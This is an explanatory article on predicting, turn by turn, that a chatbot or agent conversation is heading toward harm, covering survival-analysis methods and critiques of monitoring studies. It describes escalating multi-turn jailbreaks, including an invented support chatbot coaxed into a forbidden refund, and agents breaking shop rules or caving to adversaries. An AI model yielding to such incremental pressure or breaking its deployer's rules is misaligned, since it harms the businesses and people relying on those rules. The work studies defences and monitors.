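# Predicting that a multi-turn AI interaction is heading toward harm before the harm appears

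## What does it mean to predict harm before it appears?

Predicting harm in a multi-turn interaction means estimating, while the interaction is still running, how likely it is to reach a defined bad outcome, and raising a warning early enough for a person or another program to step in. People usually deal with chatbots and AI agents over many turns. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, calling tools such as a web browser or an order database. Some interactions end badly even though every step looked acceptable at the time. Hospitals face a similar problem in predicting sepsis, as do factories in predicting when machines will wear out, and researchers who study language models borrow methods from both fields.

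In an invented example, an online shop runs a support chatbot, and its rules forbid refunds more than thirty days after delivery. In turn 1, a customer asks how long the refund period is. In turn 2, she mentions that her blender, now ten weeks old, has become loud. In turn 3, she asks whether the shop ever makes exceptions, and the chatbot replies that it sometimes does for faulty goods. In turn 4, she asks whether loudness might count as a fault, and the chatbot agrees that it might. In turn 5, she asks for a note on her order saying that the blender is faulty, and the chatbot adds one. In turn 6, she asks it to confirm that an order with such a note can qualify for an exception. In turn 7, she asks to see a draft of the exception request. In turn 8, she asks the chatbot to submit the draft, and it grants the refund. A moderator would let any one of her messages pass if it appeared alone,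 but after reading the first six in order would have a fair idea that the conversation was heading toward a forbidden refund.

A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of turns or, for an agent, the sequence of steps in its run. A *prefix* is the part that exists at a given moment, such as turns 1 to 5, and is the only part a live program can use. The *event* is the outcome to be predicted, here the forbidden refund. Its *onset* is the first turn at which it is present, here turn 8. A *monitor* is a program that reads each new prefix, gives it a risk score and may raise an alarm, typically when the score passes a fixed threshold. The *lead time* is the number of turns from the first alarm to the onset. If the first alarm comes at turn 5, the lead time is 8 − 5 = 3 turns; if it comes at turn 9, the lead time is −1.

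Suppose another customer sends the same first five messages, gets the same replies and then accepts a repair. The monitor reads an identical prefix and gives it an identical score, so it warns about both customers or about neither. Warning about both catches the harmful conversation but also raises a false alarm, so two figures are needed to describe the monitor's performance. *Recall* is the share of harmful or failing trajectories in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless trajectories in which it raises at least one. If 40 conversations in a month end in a forbidden refund and the monitor raises an alarm in 30 of them, its recall is 75%. If it also raises an alarm in 100 of the 2,000 harmless conversations, its false-alarm rate is 5%. Lowering the alarm threshold tends to raise both figures. A third figure, the *AUROC*, doesn't depend on a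 particular threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random scores give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Judging, detecting and warning

A monitor can do three different jobs around an onset, which *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) calls response classification, failure detection and early warning. Response classification judges the finished interaction, as when an auditor at the shop reads yesterday's transcripts and picks out the forbidden refunds. Failure detection raises an alarm once the event is under way, for instance when the refund reaches the payment system. Early warning comes before the onset, at turn 5 or 6 of the blender conversation, while the chatbot can still decline or hand the customer over to a person. The shop can learn from an audit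 how often its chatbot gives in, and quick detection may let it recover the money. But only early warning helps with irreversible harm, such as when a user reads instructions for making a weapon.

The usual score, an AUROC for whole trajectories, doesn't distinguish between these jobs, because researchers commonly reduce each trajectory to its highest risk score, wherever that score occurs. A monitor whose score jumps only after the refund has gone through can then do as well as one whose score rose at turn 5. De Negri and colleagues found that monitors of one type of failure were equal by AUROC but differed widely in how much advance warning they gave. A lead time of zero is also ambiguous, because a monitor that flags turn 8 can still stop the refund if it reads the customer's message before the chatbot answers, but not if it needs to read the chatbot's answer first.

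Many safety filters read one message at a time, so they cannot give early warning of this kind of harm. They give a message the same score wherever it occurs. Customers ask every day whether a noise counts as a fault or what a form looks like, and nearly all of them want only the answer. A threshold low enough to flag those messages in the blender conversation would also flag them in ordinary conversations. With a higher threshold, the filter would flag nothing before turn 8, and might not flag that turn either.

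*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five guard models, which classify messages as safe or unsafe, on three collections of multi-turn attacks. Each guard scored every turn separately. The average lead time was negative for all five guards on all three collections, between −0.07 and −0.89 turns, so on average the warnings came after the harm. This is partly due to the set-up, since a guard that looks for harmful text in a reply can't find any until a reply contains some. Predicting harm is also difficult in conversations between people. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) gives the example of two Wikipedia editors arguing about the dates of a Belgian political crisis. One keeps asking for sources and the other keeps brushing him off. None of these comments is outright offensive, but a reader can feel the tension building, and the exchange ends in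 a personal attack.

The obvious remedy is to read more of the conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that several deployed moderation systems now take in conversation context. That may still not be enough when an attacker splits a request across several conversations. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that a defender must then link the conversations to see the intent.

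Context alone does not enable a classifier to predict harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 written trajectories in which an agent works through a task, paired so that one version stays ethical and the other leads to an overtly unethical act. In one, the agent publishes admission criteria, revises the weights in a scoring scheme and discusses which applicants suit which faculty members. Each step is normal procedure, but together they prepare a covert pre-selection of candidates. The monitor is given every step before the first overt act and must predict whether the trajectory will become unethical. Three guard models from the Qwen3Guard family got F1 scores of 0.18 to 0.26 (F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct). Labeling every trajectory unethical would score 0.67 on balanced pairs, so these guards must have missed most of the bad ones. In *Stateful Guardrails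 for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Qwen3Guard reached an AUROC of 0.997 when judging full chat transcripts. The data and measures differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the gap is consistent with judging harm and predicting it being separate skills.

People did much better on the *PreAct-Bench* task, with an F1 of 0.907. That score is somewhat inflated because the researchers dropped annotators who scored below 0.3, but it still suggests that the prefixes contain usable clues.

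### Where trajectories go wrong

Research on prediction has concentrated on three settings. The first is the escalating jailbreak, in which the user steers the conversation. A *jailbreak* is a user's attempt to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. An escalating jailbreak spreads the attempt over several turns, each going slightly further than the last. The blender conversation resembles a mild version of this in a commercial setting.

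In manipulative or psychologically harmful conversations, it is often unclear whether the model is manipulating the user or the two are reinforcing each other's ideas. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on logs from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many of those conversations centred on the belief that the chatbot was conscious, and users formed strong friendships or romantic attachments with it. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI acknowledges that a message can look harmless by itself while the pattern across one long conversation, or several conversations, is worrying. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), the company described updates meant to help its chatbot recognise risk that emerges over time.

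An agent can head toward harm without anyone pushing it. It may misread a file early in its run, build on the misreading for thirty steps and hand in work that fails. It may also gradually depart from the task or the limits its user gave it, which researchers call *task drift*.

### What counts as the event

Every prediction depends on how the event is defined, and a small change in the definition can change the lead time even when the monitor stays the same. If the shop had defined the event as a false note on an order, the onset in the blender conversation would be turn 5, and an alarm at turn 5 would have a lead time of zero turns instead of three.

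For jailbreaks, Yan and colleagues define the onset of harm as the first response that at least two of three classifiers flag as harmful. This places the onset of each successful attack at a specific turn, but it relies on the classifiers being right. They also quote an earlier finding that there is "surprisingly no consensus" on how to judge whether a jailbreak has succeeded. Some researchers look only at the last response, while others check whether any response in the conversation was harmful.

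A wrong answer is easier to identify. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) put 700 academic questions to nine language models and kept the conversations in which the first answer was right. They then challenged the model with up to eight follow-up messages, such as claims that an expert or everyone else disagreed. The event is the first wrong answer. Each question has a known answer, so there is little room for dispute about when the event occurs. But whether the error harms anyone depends on who was asking and why.

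Research on arguments between people often lets moderators decide what counts as harm. In one of the two datasets that Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built, the event to predict is a comment that moderators of a Reddit debating forum removed for rudeness or hostility. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) later extended that dataset to 19,578 conversations. These labels have the advantage of recording real decisions, but a model trained on them learns to predict moderation. Moderators miss some toxic comments, so a conversation with an overlooked insult is labelled civil. For their other dataset, of Wikipedia discussions, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil had crowdworkers look for personal attacks and check that every earlier comment was civil. Without that check, a forecasting model could score well by detecting hostility that was already there.

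For agents, the easiest label to collect is the final result. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on runs labeled only by whether the task succeeded. Nobody has to read the steps, so the method scales well, but the labels don't mark an onset in the sense used above. The paper measures lead time back from the end of the run, so an alarm five steps before the end may come forty steps after the mistake that caused the failure. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses a definition closer to the cause, the first critical error that the agent does not correct. This separates sound prefixes from those already heading toward failure, but it requires someone to find the error.

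With definitions this different, a lead time of two turns in one study and two turns in another are not the same achievement.

### Harm without a first moment

Harm from a refund, a set of weapon instructions or a wrong answer can be traced to a specific turn, but the start of manipulation is harder to place. In *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour by language models, the judge compares the user's stance and reasoning at the first turn with those at the last, and scores how far they have shifted. The judge counts changes in how the user understands the matter or weighs the risks, but not a softer tone. The score applies to the whole dialogue, with no single turn marked as the start of the manipulation.

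The onset of a delusion is also hard to place. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes delusions growing over twelve-turn conversations in four phases. A person starts with everyday requests (turns 1 to 3), begins to voice unusual ideas and look for confirmation (4 to 6), becomes fixed in those ideas and treats the chatbot as their only confidant (7 to 9), and finally proposes to act on them (10 to 12). One could defend turn 4, turn 7 or turn 10 as the onset. An alarm at turn 6 would be two turns late if the onset is turn 4, one turn early if it is turn 7, and four turns early if it is turn 10.

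In two studies, raters agreed only moderately on whether manipulation or delusions were present, so they would be unlikely to agree on the turn at which either began. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five annotators read dialogues and decided whether each contained manipulation. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for complete agreement), was 0.43. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), raters reviewed 185 reports of harm and reached a kappa of 0.52 on whether delusions were present, though many of the reports were short and written afterwards, which probably lowered agreement. Even for ordinary arguments, Tran and colleagues consider labels for each comment "difficult—if not impossible" to obtain, because a rater would have to judge at every moment whether the conversation was on its way to derailing. They use only the label of the final comment.

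Agents can also fail gradually. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents many times from intermediate steps of failed runs and measured how often they still succeeded. In some runs, one step accounted for at least half of the total loss in the chance of success, which they call a cliff. In others, the chance fell gradually over many steps, which they call erosion. Marking a single onset is reasonable for a cliff but rather arbitrary for erosion.

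### When the label is wrong

Lead time is the number of turns between the alarm and the onset of harm. The alarm's turn is recorded, but the onset is usually labeled by a judge, now often another language model, and judges make mistakes. If a judge places the forbidden refund at turn 10 instead of turn 8, an alarm at turn 9 counts as a warning even though the refund has already been issued. Labeling the onset too late overstates a monitor's lead time, and labeling it too early understates it.

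Whether a monitor warns in time can depend on the rule for counting a response as harmful. Yan and colleagues kept their monitor the same and changed only how many of the three classifiers had to call a response harmful. The monitor's average lead time was 1.11 turns when two had to agree and 1.54 when all three did. When one was enough, it fell to −1.53, so the same alarms came, on average, about a turn and a half too late. The monitor still outperformed its rivals under every rule, so the choice of rule did not change which monitor came out best.

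De Negri and colleagues studied an obvious failure, in which a model falls into a loop and repeats itself until it runs out of room. A language model acting as a judge marked where each loop began, and human reviewers then checked its labels by reading the responses. In the cases that both called loops, reviewers kept the judge's onset 74% to 92% of the time, depending on which of three models had written the text. Most corrections were small. But for one of the models, 13 of 139 onsets were off by at least 256 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and in ten of those the judge had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. Correcting the labels lowered the share of tokens that monitors flagged just before the onset, by up to 5 percentage points on familiar types of prompt and up to 12 on unfamiliar ones. Only one reviewer read each response, so the study doesn't show how much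 two careful reviewers would differ. The results also depend on a convention, because De Negri and colleagues put the onset at the first token of the first loop, before any repetition is visible. If they had put it where the repetition begins to show, every lead time would have been longer.

The judges do worse on subtler failures. Shen and colleagues had four language models mark the first mistake in 57 coding runs, most of which had failed. Two closely related models nearly always agreed, but no other pair chose the same step in more than 21 runs. The researchers also restarted the agent from just before and just after each marked step, and at about two thirds of the steps its chance of success did not drop. A lead time counted back from one of those steps measures the distance to a point where the agent did not become less likely to succeed.

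### Failing a task and doing harm

An agent can fail without hurting anyone, or succeed by doing something it should not have done. Huang and colleagues provide a rare count of both. They checked 359 runs of retail customer-service agents, a setting close to the blender example, against five shop rules, such as which orders an agent may cancel and where a refund may go. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule, including six that broke the rule on refunds. Of the 94 failed runs, 19 broke a rule. Rule-breaking was more common among failures (20% against 8%), but slightly more than half of the runs that broke a rule had been counted as successes. A monitor that predicted failure perfectly would have missed those 21 runs and raised an alarm on 75 failed runs in which the check found no violation of these rules.

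Breaking a shop's rule is itself a minor harm, and five rules are a narrow test. Still, the count is a reason to be careful with the research on agents. Much of that research concerns failed tasks, which are plentiful and easy to check automatically. *PreAct-Bench* does use an unethical act as the event to predict, but its trajectories are texts that a language model was instructed to write.

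## How is the risk at each turn calculated?

Once researchers have defined an event and marked its onset in past trajectories, they can estimate how likely it is to happen at each turn of a new one. The method comes from survival analysis, a branch of statistics that grew out of actuarial and medical life tables. Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, showed how to estimate the risk of death or breakdown from measurements of each individual. De Kock and Vlachos (2021), in *Survival text regression for time-to-event prediction in conversations*, applied the method to Wikipedia discussions, with a personal attack as the event and time counted in utterances. Earlier researchers had predicted only whether an attack would come, whereas De Kock and Vlachos also predicted when. Li and colleagues later did the same for language models that give up a correct answer under pressure.

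### From hazard to forecast

Let T be the turn at which the event happens. The *hazard* at turn t is the probability that the event happens at that turn, given that it has not happened before:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The *survival function* is the probability that the event has not happened by the end of turn t, or S(t) = P(T > t). To be safe after turn 3, a conversation must get through turn 1, then turn 2, then turn 3. Its chance of getting through each turn it reaches is 1 − h, so the chances multiply:

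S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The table below follows 1,000 invented conversations.

| Turn | Safe at the start of the turn | Event at this turn | Hazard h(t) | Survival S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 980 | 30 | 3.1% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 950 | 50 | 5.3% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 900 | 90 | 10.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 810 | 90 | 11.1% | 0.72 |

Ninety conversations fail at turn 4 and ninety more at turn 5, but the hazard is higher at turn 5 because fewer conversations are left.

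A monitor usually needs the chance of the event within the next few turns. Of the conversations that are safe after turn t, a share S(t + k)/S(t) will still be safe k turns later. The rest will have failed:

P(T ≤ t + k | T > t) = 1 − S(t + k)/S(t)

With S(3) = 0.90 and S(5) = 0.72, a conversation that is still safe after turn 3 has a 1 − 0.72/0.90 = 20% risk of failing over the next two turns. The table gives the same answer, since 180 of the 900 conversations that survive turn 3 fail at turn 4 or 5. Li and colleagues' monitor uses this formula with k = 2 and recalculates the risk after every turn.

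If a run can end in several ways, such as in harm, task completion or a safe stop, each ending has its own hazard. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) calls the resulting chance of harm a cumulative incidence. This is the sum, over all turns, of the hazard of harm at each turn multiplied by the chance that the run has not yet ended in any way.

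The forecast formula is harder to use during a live conversation because, after turn 3, the hazards at turns 4 and 5 depend partly on messages that nobody has written yet. One option is to assume that the conversation will go on much as before, and another is to forecast how it will change. A third is to skip the separate hazards and learn directly, from many past prefixes, how often the event followed within k turns. De Kock and Vlachos use a method similar to the third. They take a snapshot of each discussion after every utterance from the fifth onward and train their models to predict how many utterances remain before an attack. The snapshots turned 3,466 discussions into 11,146 training examples.

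### Fitting the hazard to data

The table above gives all conversations the same hazard at a given turn, so it is of little use to a monitor that has to tell them apart. The hazard needs to depend on features of the conversation, such as how many concessions the chatbot has made. *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022), a tutorial for medical researchers, explains how to estimate such a hazard with an ordinary classifier.

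The trick is to build a table with one row per conversation per turn. Each row holds the turn number, the features at that turn and an outcome, which is 1 if the event happens at that turn and 0 if it doesn't. The blender conversation, with its forbidden refund at turn 8, supplies seven rows with outcome 0 and one with outcome 1. If the customer who accepts a repair leaves after turn 6, her conversation supplies six rows, all with outcome 0. A conversation supplies no rows after its event. The researcher then fits a logistic regression to all the rows:

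log(h / (1 − h)) = a(t) + b·x

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the event. The term a(t) is the starting level for turn t, x is a feature, and b is its weight. If the log-odds are −4 without the feature, the hazard is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 1.8%. A feature that adds 2 raises the log-odds to −2 and the hazard to 1/(1 + e²), or about 11.9%. Adding 2 always multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, but its effect on the probability depends on the log-odds without the feature. If those are 0, adding 2 raises the hazard from 50% to about 88%.

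*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports a weight of this size. Agents in the study had 20 chances to take a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one, and taking the small reward counted as the event. Giving the agent the persona of a child instead of an adult had a weight of 2.16, which multiplies the odds of the event by 8.65.

A classifier can treat the rows from one conversation as separate cases even if they are not independent, as Suresh and colleagues point out. Suppose a conversation fails at turn 3. Under the hazard model, the probability of that history is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × h(3). A classifier that treats the three turns as unrelated rows with outcomes 0, 0 and 1 assigns them the same product, so the weights that fit the classifier best also fit the hazard model best. Researchers should still keep rows from the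 same conversation together when they divide their data into training and test sets. Otherwise they would be testing the model on conversations that it had partly seen.

Any classifier that outputs probabilities can replace the logistic regression. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) calls this approach "survival stacking" and warns that it can require a lot of computation. For eight-turn chats, the table has at most eight rows per conversation. Bogdanov and colleagues ran 84,540 trajectories of up to 20 steps, which could give almost 1.7 million rows.

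### What the main families of models assume

The Cox proportional hazards model is the best-known alternative to the logistic one. It multiplies a baseline hazard, shared by all conversations, by a factor that depends on the features:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b·x)

A feature that doubles the hazard at turn 1 must therefore also double it at turn 7. Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026), in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model*, compare the fitting procedure to a lottery. At each event, every conversation still running holds exp(b·x) tickets. Suppose three conversations hold 1, 2 and 5 tickets, and the one with 5 fails. The model gave that outcome a probability of 5/8. The baseline hazard multiplies all three risks equally and cancels out, so researchers can estimate the weights without knowing whether risk rises or falls as conversations go on. But a monitor needs actual probabilities,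 which require estimating the baseline in a second step.

The Cox model is an awkward fit for turn-based data because it assumes continuous time, in which no two events coincide, whereas many conversations fail at the same numbered turn. Cox anticipated this problem and proposed the logistic form for discrete time. The assumption of proportional hazards is a more serious weakness. If a sudden change of subject triples the risk at turn 2 but makes no difference at turn 7, the model estimates a single ratio somewhere in between, which underestimates the risk at turn 2 and overestimates it at turn 7. The logistic model has a similar limitation, since a fixed weight multiplies the odds by the same amount at every turn.

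Cox suggested checking the assumption by adding a new feature equal to the original one multiplied by time. Suppose the logarithm of the hazard ratio is then 1.2 − 0.2t. The ratio is about 2.7 at turn 1 and falls to 1 at turn 6, so the original feature raises the risk only before turn 6. Keeping the new feature in the model also fixes the problem.

Another common check uses Schoenfeld residuals. Each time a conversation fails, the researcher takes the feature's value in that conversation and subtracts its average among all conversations still running, weighted by their estimated risk. If hazards are proportional, these differences show no trend over the turns. Li and colleagues found a trend for abrupt changes between one user message and the next (p = 0.032), but not for *cumulative drift*, the sum of all such changes so far (p = 0.156). They conclude that the assumption holds for cumulative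 drift, which slightly overstates the result because the test only failed to find a violation.

Accelerated failure time models are based on the assumption that features stretch or shrink the time to an event. The logarithm of that time is a weighted sum of features plus a random error, whose distribution the researcher chooses. A feature with an acceleration factor of 0.5 halves the time, so a conversation that would have failed at turn 8 fails at turn 4. These models can predict the time directly. They use data efficiently when the chosen distribution is right, but their estimates can be biased when it is wrong. The popular Weibull version allows only a hazard that always rises, always falls or stays level. Bogdanov and colleagues found that some language models had one peak of risk early in the run and another late, which a Weibull model cannot reproduce.

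Li and colleagues selected a Weibull accelerated failure time model for their monitor. Its hazard is (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1), where k sets the shape and λ the time scale, and features act only on λ. Changing λ multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn, so the model assumes proportional hazards, as Cox models do. Li and colleagues preferred accelerated failure time models to Cox models partly because the former do not require proportional hazards, but that is true only of some versions, not the Weibull. The Weibull model's better predictions in their tests must have come from something else, possibly the inputs it received.

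A random survival forest does not assume that the hazard has a particular shape or that hazards are proportional. It consists of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the conversations. At every branch, the algorithm tries splits on a few randomly chosen features and keeps the one that best separates early failures from late ones. Each group at the end of a tree has its own hazard curve, and the forest averages the curves of the groups into which a new conversation falls. This can capture features that matter only in combination, such as a request for a draft that is risky only after the chatbot has made concessions. But every final group needs enough failures for a reliable curve, which is a problem when harm is rare. The forest also has no basis for estimating hazards beyond the last turn in its data. Suresh and colleagues note that machine-learning methods, despite their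 flexibility, have had mixed success compared with Cox models.

Neural networks can extend these models or replace them, and De Kock and Vlachos tried both. In DeepSurv, a network replaces the weighted sum in the Cox model, so the model can learn complicated effects but still assumes proportional hazards. DeepHit does not make that assumption and outputs a separate probability for each future timestep.

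Both of these networks received hand-built features, such as counts of polite phrases. A recurrent network can instead read a trajectory step by step and keep a running summary. Huang and colleagues use one to estimate the probability that an agent's run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. Because the summary reflects earlier steps, the estimated risk after the same failed tool call can be low in one run and high in another. *auton-survival* (2022), a software package, includes recurrent models that re-estimate the remaining time to the event at every step. *DreamGuard* (2026) trains a network with two outputs, one for danger at the current step and one for risk building up over the prefix.

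These networks make few assumptions about the shape of risk, but they depend heavily on enough failures to learn from and on future trajectories resembling past ones. Their scores are also hard to explain. Memory does not always help, since a network without a running summary ranked risky prefixes slightly better on two of the four agent benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used.

### Features that change during the conversation

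Most useful features of a conversation change from turn to turn. The table has one row per turn, so each row can hold new values. In the blender conversation, the chatbot makes its first concession in turn 3, another in turn 4 and a third in turn 5. A running count of earlier concessions is 0 in row 3, 1 in row 4, 2 in row 5 and 3 in row 6.

The count in row 5 leaves out the concession made in turn 5. The event happens in the chatbot's reply, so a monitor meant to act before the reply can use only what came before it. Therneau and colleagues state the general rule as a ban on looking into the future. In their example, a blood measurement is 0.9 on day 0 and 1.5 on day 90. The correct entry for day 45 is 0.9, not the midpoint, 1.2, because on day 45 nobody knew that the value would reach 1.5.

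Changing features also complicate forecasts. Statisticians distinguish external features, such as the weather, which change regardless of what the patient does, from internal ones, such as the patient's blood pressure. *Time-varying covariates and coefficients in Cox regression models* recommends Cox models with changing features mainly for the external kind. The alternative is a joint model, which estimates the path of the feature and the risk of the event together. Nearly every feature of interest in a conversation is internal, because what the user writes next depends on what the chatbot just answered. A monitor can still estimate the hazard at the current turn from current values, but to forecast several turns ahead it also has to model how those values will change.

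### When a feature reveals the future

The most common mistake in this kind of analysis is to compute a feature over the whole conversation and then use it to explain how long the conversation lasted. Such a feature can correlate with length even if it is unrelated to the event.

Suppose 1,000 conversations last up to two turns, and each one stops if it fails. At every turn, half of the users say "thanks", which has no effect on anything. The hazard is 20% at both turns for everyone. At turn 1, 500 users say thanks and 500 don't, and 100 conversations fail in each group. Of the 800 that continue, 200 end up with no thanks, 400 with one and 200 with two. A fifth of each group fails at turn 2. Sorting the conversations by their final number of thanks gives this result:

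| Thanks in the whole conversation | Conversations | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 140 | 47% |
| 1 | 500 | 180 | 36% |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 20% |

Every conversation with two thanks must have survived turn 1, so counting thanks over the whole conversation makes thanking look strongly protective even though the hazard is the same without it. The error disappears if the row for each turn counts only the thanks said up to that turn. The hazard at turn 1 is then 20% with or without thanks. At turn 2, 40 of the 200 conversations with no thanks fail, as do 80 of the 400 with one and 40 of the 200 with two, which is 20% in each group.

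The effect can be large in real data. Therneau and colleagues took records of patients with advanced lung cancer, assumed monthly visits and randomly labeled 5% of the patients at each visit as having "responded" to treatment. Patients who lived longer had more chances to receive the label. A Cox model gave a hazard ratio of 1.9 between the groups, with a p-value below 0.001.

Therneau and colleagues also describe a flawed study of breast cancer that grouped patients by the share of their planned chemotherapy they eventually received. Patients who died early could not complete their treatment, so low doses appeared to cause early death. They say this false result harmed patients, because it could encourage doctors to put off necessary dose reductions. Dividing the dose each patient received by the dose planned up to their last visit did not solve the problem. Doctors tend to reduce doses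 in later cycles, so patients who lived longer had lower shares, which made smaller doses look protective.

The same bias may affect one of the main findings of Li and colleagues. Their accelerated failure time models use summaries of whole conversations, including cumulative drift. If the sum stops when the model gives a wrong answer, a conversation that survives eight turns will tend to have more drift than one that fails at turn 2, regardless of how drift affects the risk. The models estimated that cumulative drift lengthens survival by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. The paper cites this as evidence that the protective effect is "not a statistical artifact", but these models cannot rule out an artifact. The Cox model in the same study avoids this particular bias by using the running sum at each turn, and it also showed a protective effect, so the finding may be partly real. But the paper also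 describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 turns against at least 7.8 for the low-risk group, which is hard to reconcile with drift being protective.

At turn 3, a monitor cannot measure how much a conversation will have drifted by turn 8. A monitor tested on finished conversations using sums that include later turns would therefore perform worse when running live. De Kock and Vlachos avoided this by calculating all their features, including averages and trends, only up to the point of prediction.

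Information about the future should appear only in the outcome that a model learns to predict, not in its inputs. Huang and colleagues, for instance, use when and how each past run ended to work out whether a given step was close to failure, but they never give the network those facts as inputs. One way to check a set of features is to delete everything after turn t from a finished conversation, recalculate the features and compare them with the original row for turn t. If a value has changed, the original contained information from later turns.

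## What makes failure more likely as an interaction goes on?

Li and colleagues studied what makes a language model give up a correct answer under pressure. They fitted Cox models, accelerated failure time models and a random survival forest to the same set of conversations, which had up to eight rounds each and 36,951 turns in total. They kept a fifth of the conversations for testing.

They compared the hazard models by two measures. The *concordance index* is the share of conversation pairs, among those where one clearly failed before the other, in which the hazard model gave the higher risk to the one that failed first. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. The differences were small, with the forest scoring 0.845, the two Cox models 0.861 and 0.868, and the best accelerated failure time models 0.874.

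The *Brier score* measures the error in the predicted probabilities themselves. Suppose a model gives a conversation an 80% chance of getting through round 3 without a wrong answer. The squared error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the conversation gets through and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The integrated Brier score averages these errors over conversations and rounds, and lower is better. The accelerated failure time models scored about 0.18, the forest 0.19 and the Cox models 0.34.

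The Cox models did worse than an uninformative forecast of 50% for every conversation in every round, which would score 0.25. They ranked conversations almost as well as their rivals did, so the gap in scores probably comes from how the researchers turned the rankings into probabilities. The scores for round 8 are suspiciously low, falling to 0.027 for the Weibull model and 0.000 for a log-normal one. A score of zero would mean that the model predicted with certainty, and correctly, which conversations would survive, which is implausible for a model with a concordance of 0.87. Li and colleagues say these models capture late-stage risk better, but that can hardly explain a perfect score, and the low figures reduce the averages on which the models beat the others.

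### A monitor with two turns' notice

Li and colleagues tried their Weibull monitor on 140 test conversations. It raised an alarm in about 67 of the 88 that failed (76%), with a median lead time of two turns, and in about 10 of the 52 that had no wrong answer by round 8 (19%). The ratio of correct to false alarms depends on how often conversations fail. Most of these did, but where failures are rare, the same false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

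Two turns is a fair amount of warning in an eight-turn conversation, but the sample is small, and the paper doesn't explain why. Nine language models and 700 questions could yield up to 6,300 conversations, and a fifth of those would be 1,260, far more than 140. The challenges also came from a fixed script, so the monitor was tested on the same few messages it had learned from. Real users word their objections in many more ways.

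### Sudden shifts and gradual drift

Li and colleagues' central claim is that sudden shifts in the meaning of a user's messages are "catastrophic" and that gradual drift is protective, perhaps because models adapt to it. To measure drift, a program converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The drift between two messages is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and about 1 when the messages are unrelated. In the Cox model, sudden drift from one message to the next had hazard ratios from about 1.2 for Gemini to 4.6 for GPT-4o. Cumulative drift, the running total, had ratios of roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

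There are several reasons to doubt this, none of which the paper discusses. The user's messages were stock sentences such as "Are you sure?", some with a wrong answer inserted, so drift depended mostly on which stock sentence followed which. A large jump might simply mean that the new message was a more forceful challenge, which could make a model give in regardless of how similar it was to the previous message.

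The two measures also overlap because the running total includes the latest shift. A larger shift raises both, so if they are on the same scale, its full effect is the product of the two hazard ratios. With a ratio of 2.8 for the sudden shift and 0.5 for the total, a shift one unit larger multiplies the risk at that turn by 1.4 rather than 2.8.

Summing drift over whole conversations could also make drift look protective if recording stopped at the first wrong answer. The total of 36,951 turns is not a multiple of eight, so some conversations must have fewer than eight recorded rounds.

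In the paper's risk groups, the conversations with the most cumulative drift failed soonest, which seems to contradict the claim that drift is protective. But the table lists a different high-risk group for each of six hazard models, with median survival between 4.1 and 4.6 rounds. The researchers may have sorted conversations by predicted risk and described the sorting wrongly, which would explain the table. If so, the contradiction disappears, but the groups are not evidence about drift in particular, because predicted risk also depends on the language model, the subject and the difficulty of the question.

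The claim about sudden shifts is better supported than the claim about gradual drift, because a single shift doesn't grow with the length of the conversation. But the experiment can't separate a change in meaning from a change in pressure.

It is also unclear whether the risk rises from round to round. Li and colleagues write that it "accelerates", citing the failed test of proportional hazards. But that test concerns the ratio of risk between conversations, which can change even if the overall risk falls or stays level. Elsewhere they suggest that models may stabilize after surviving several shifts, which would mean the risk falls.

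### Repeated attempts at misuse

Two studies from 2026 count time in attempts instead of turns. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measured how many attempts an automated adversary needs to get an agent to complete a harmful task. It used 44 tasks, each worded four ways, for a total of 176 cases. Each case allowed up to ten attempts, and each attempt was a conversation of up to ten turns. The study recorded the first attempt in which a judge model found every stage of the task complete. In English, the adversary succeeded in about 29% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85% against Qwen3-Next.

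The researchers also tested three of the models in six other languages and used a Cox model to check whether language changes the risk. Some harmful tasks are much easier to get a model to do than others, so they *stratified* the Cox model by task, giving each task its own baseline hazard. In the lottery version, each draw then includes only attempts at the same task, so a Hindi attempt is compared with English attempts at that task.

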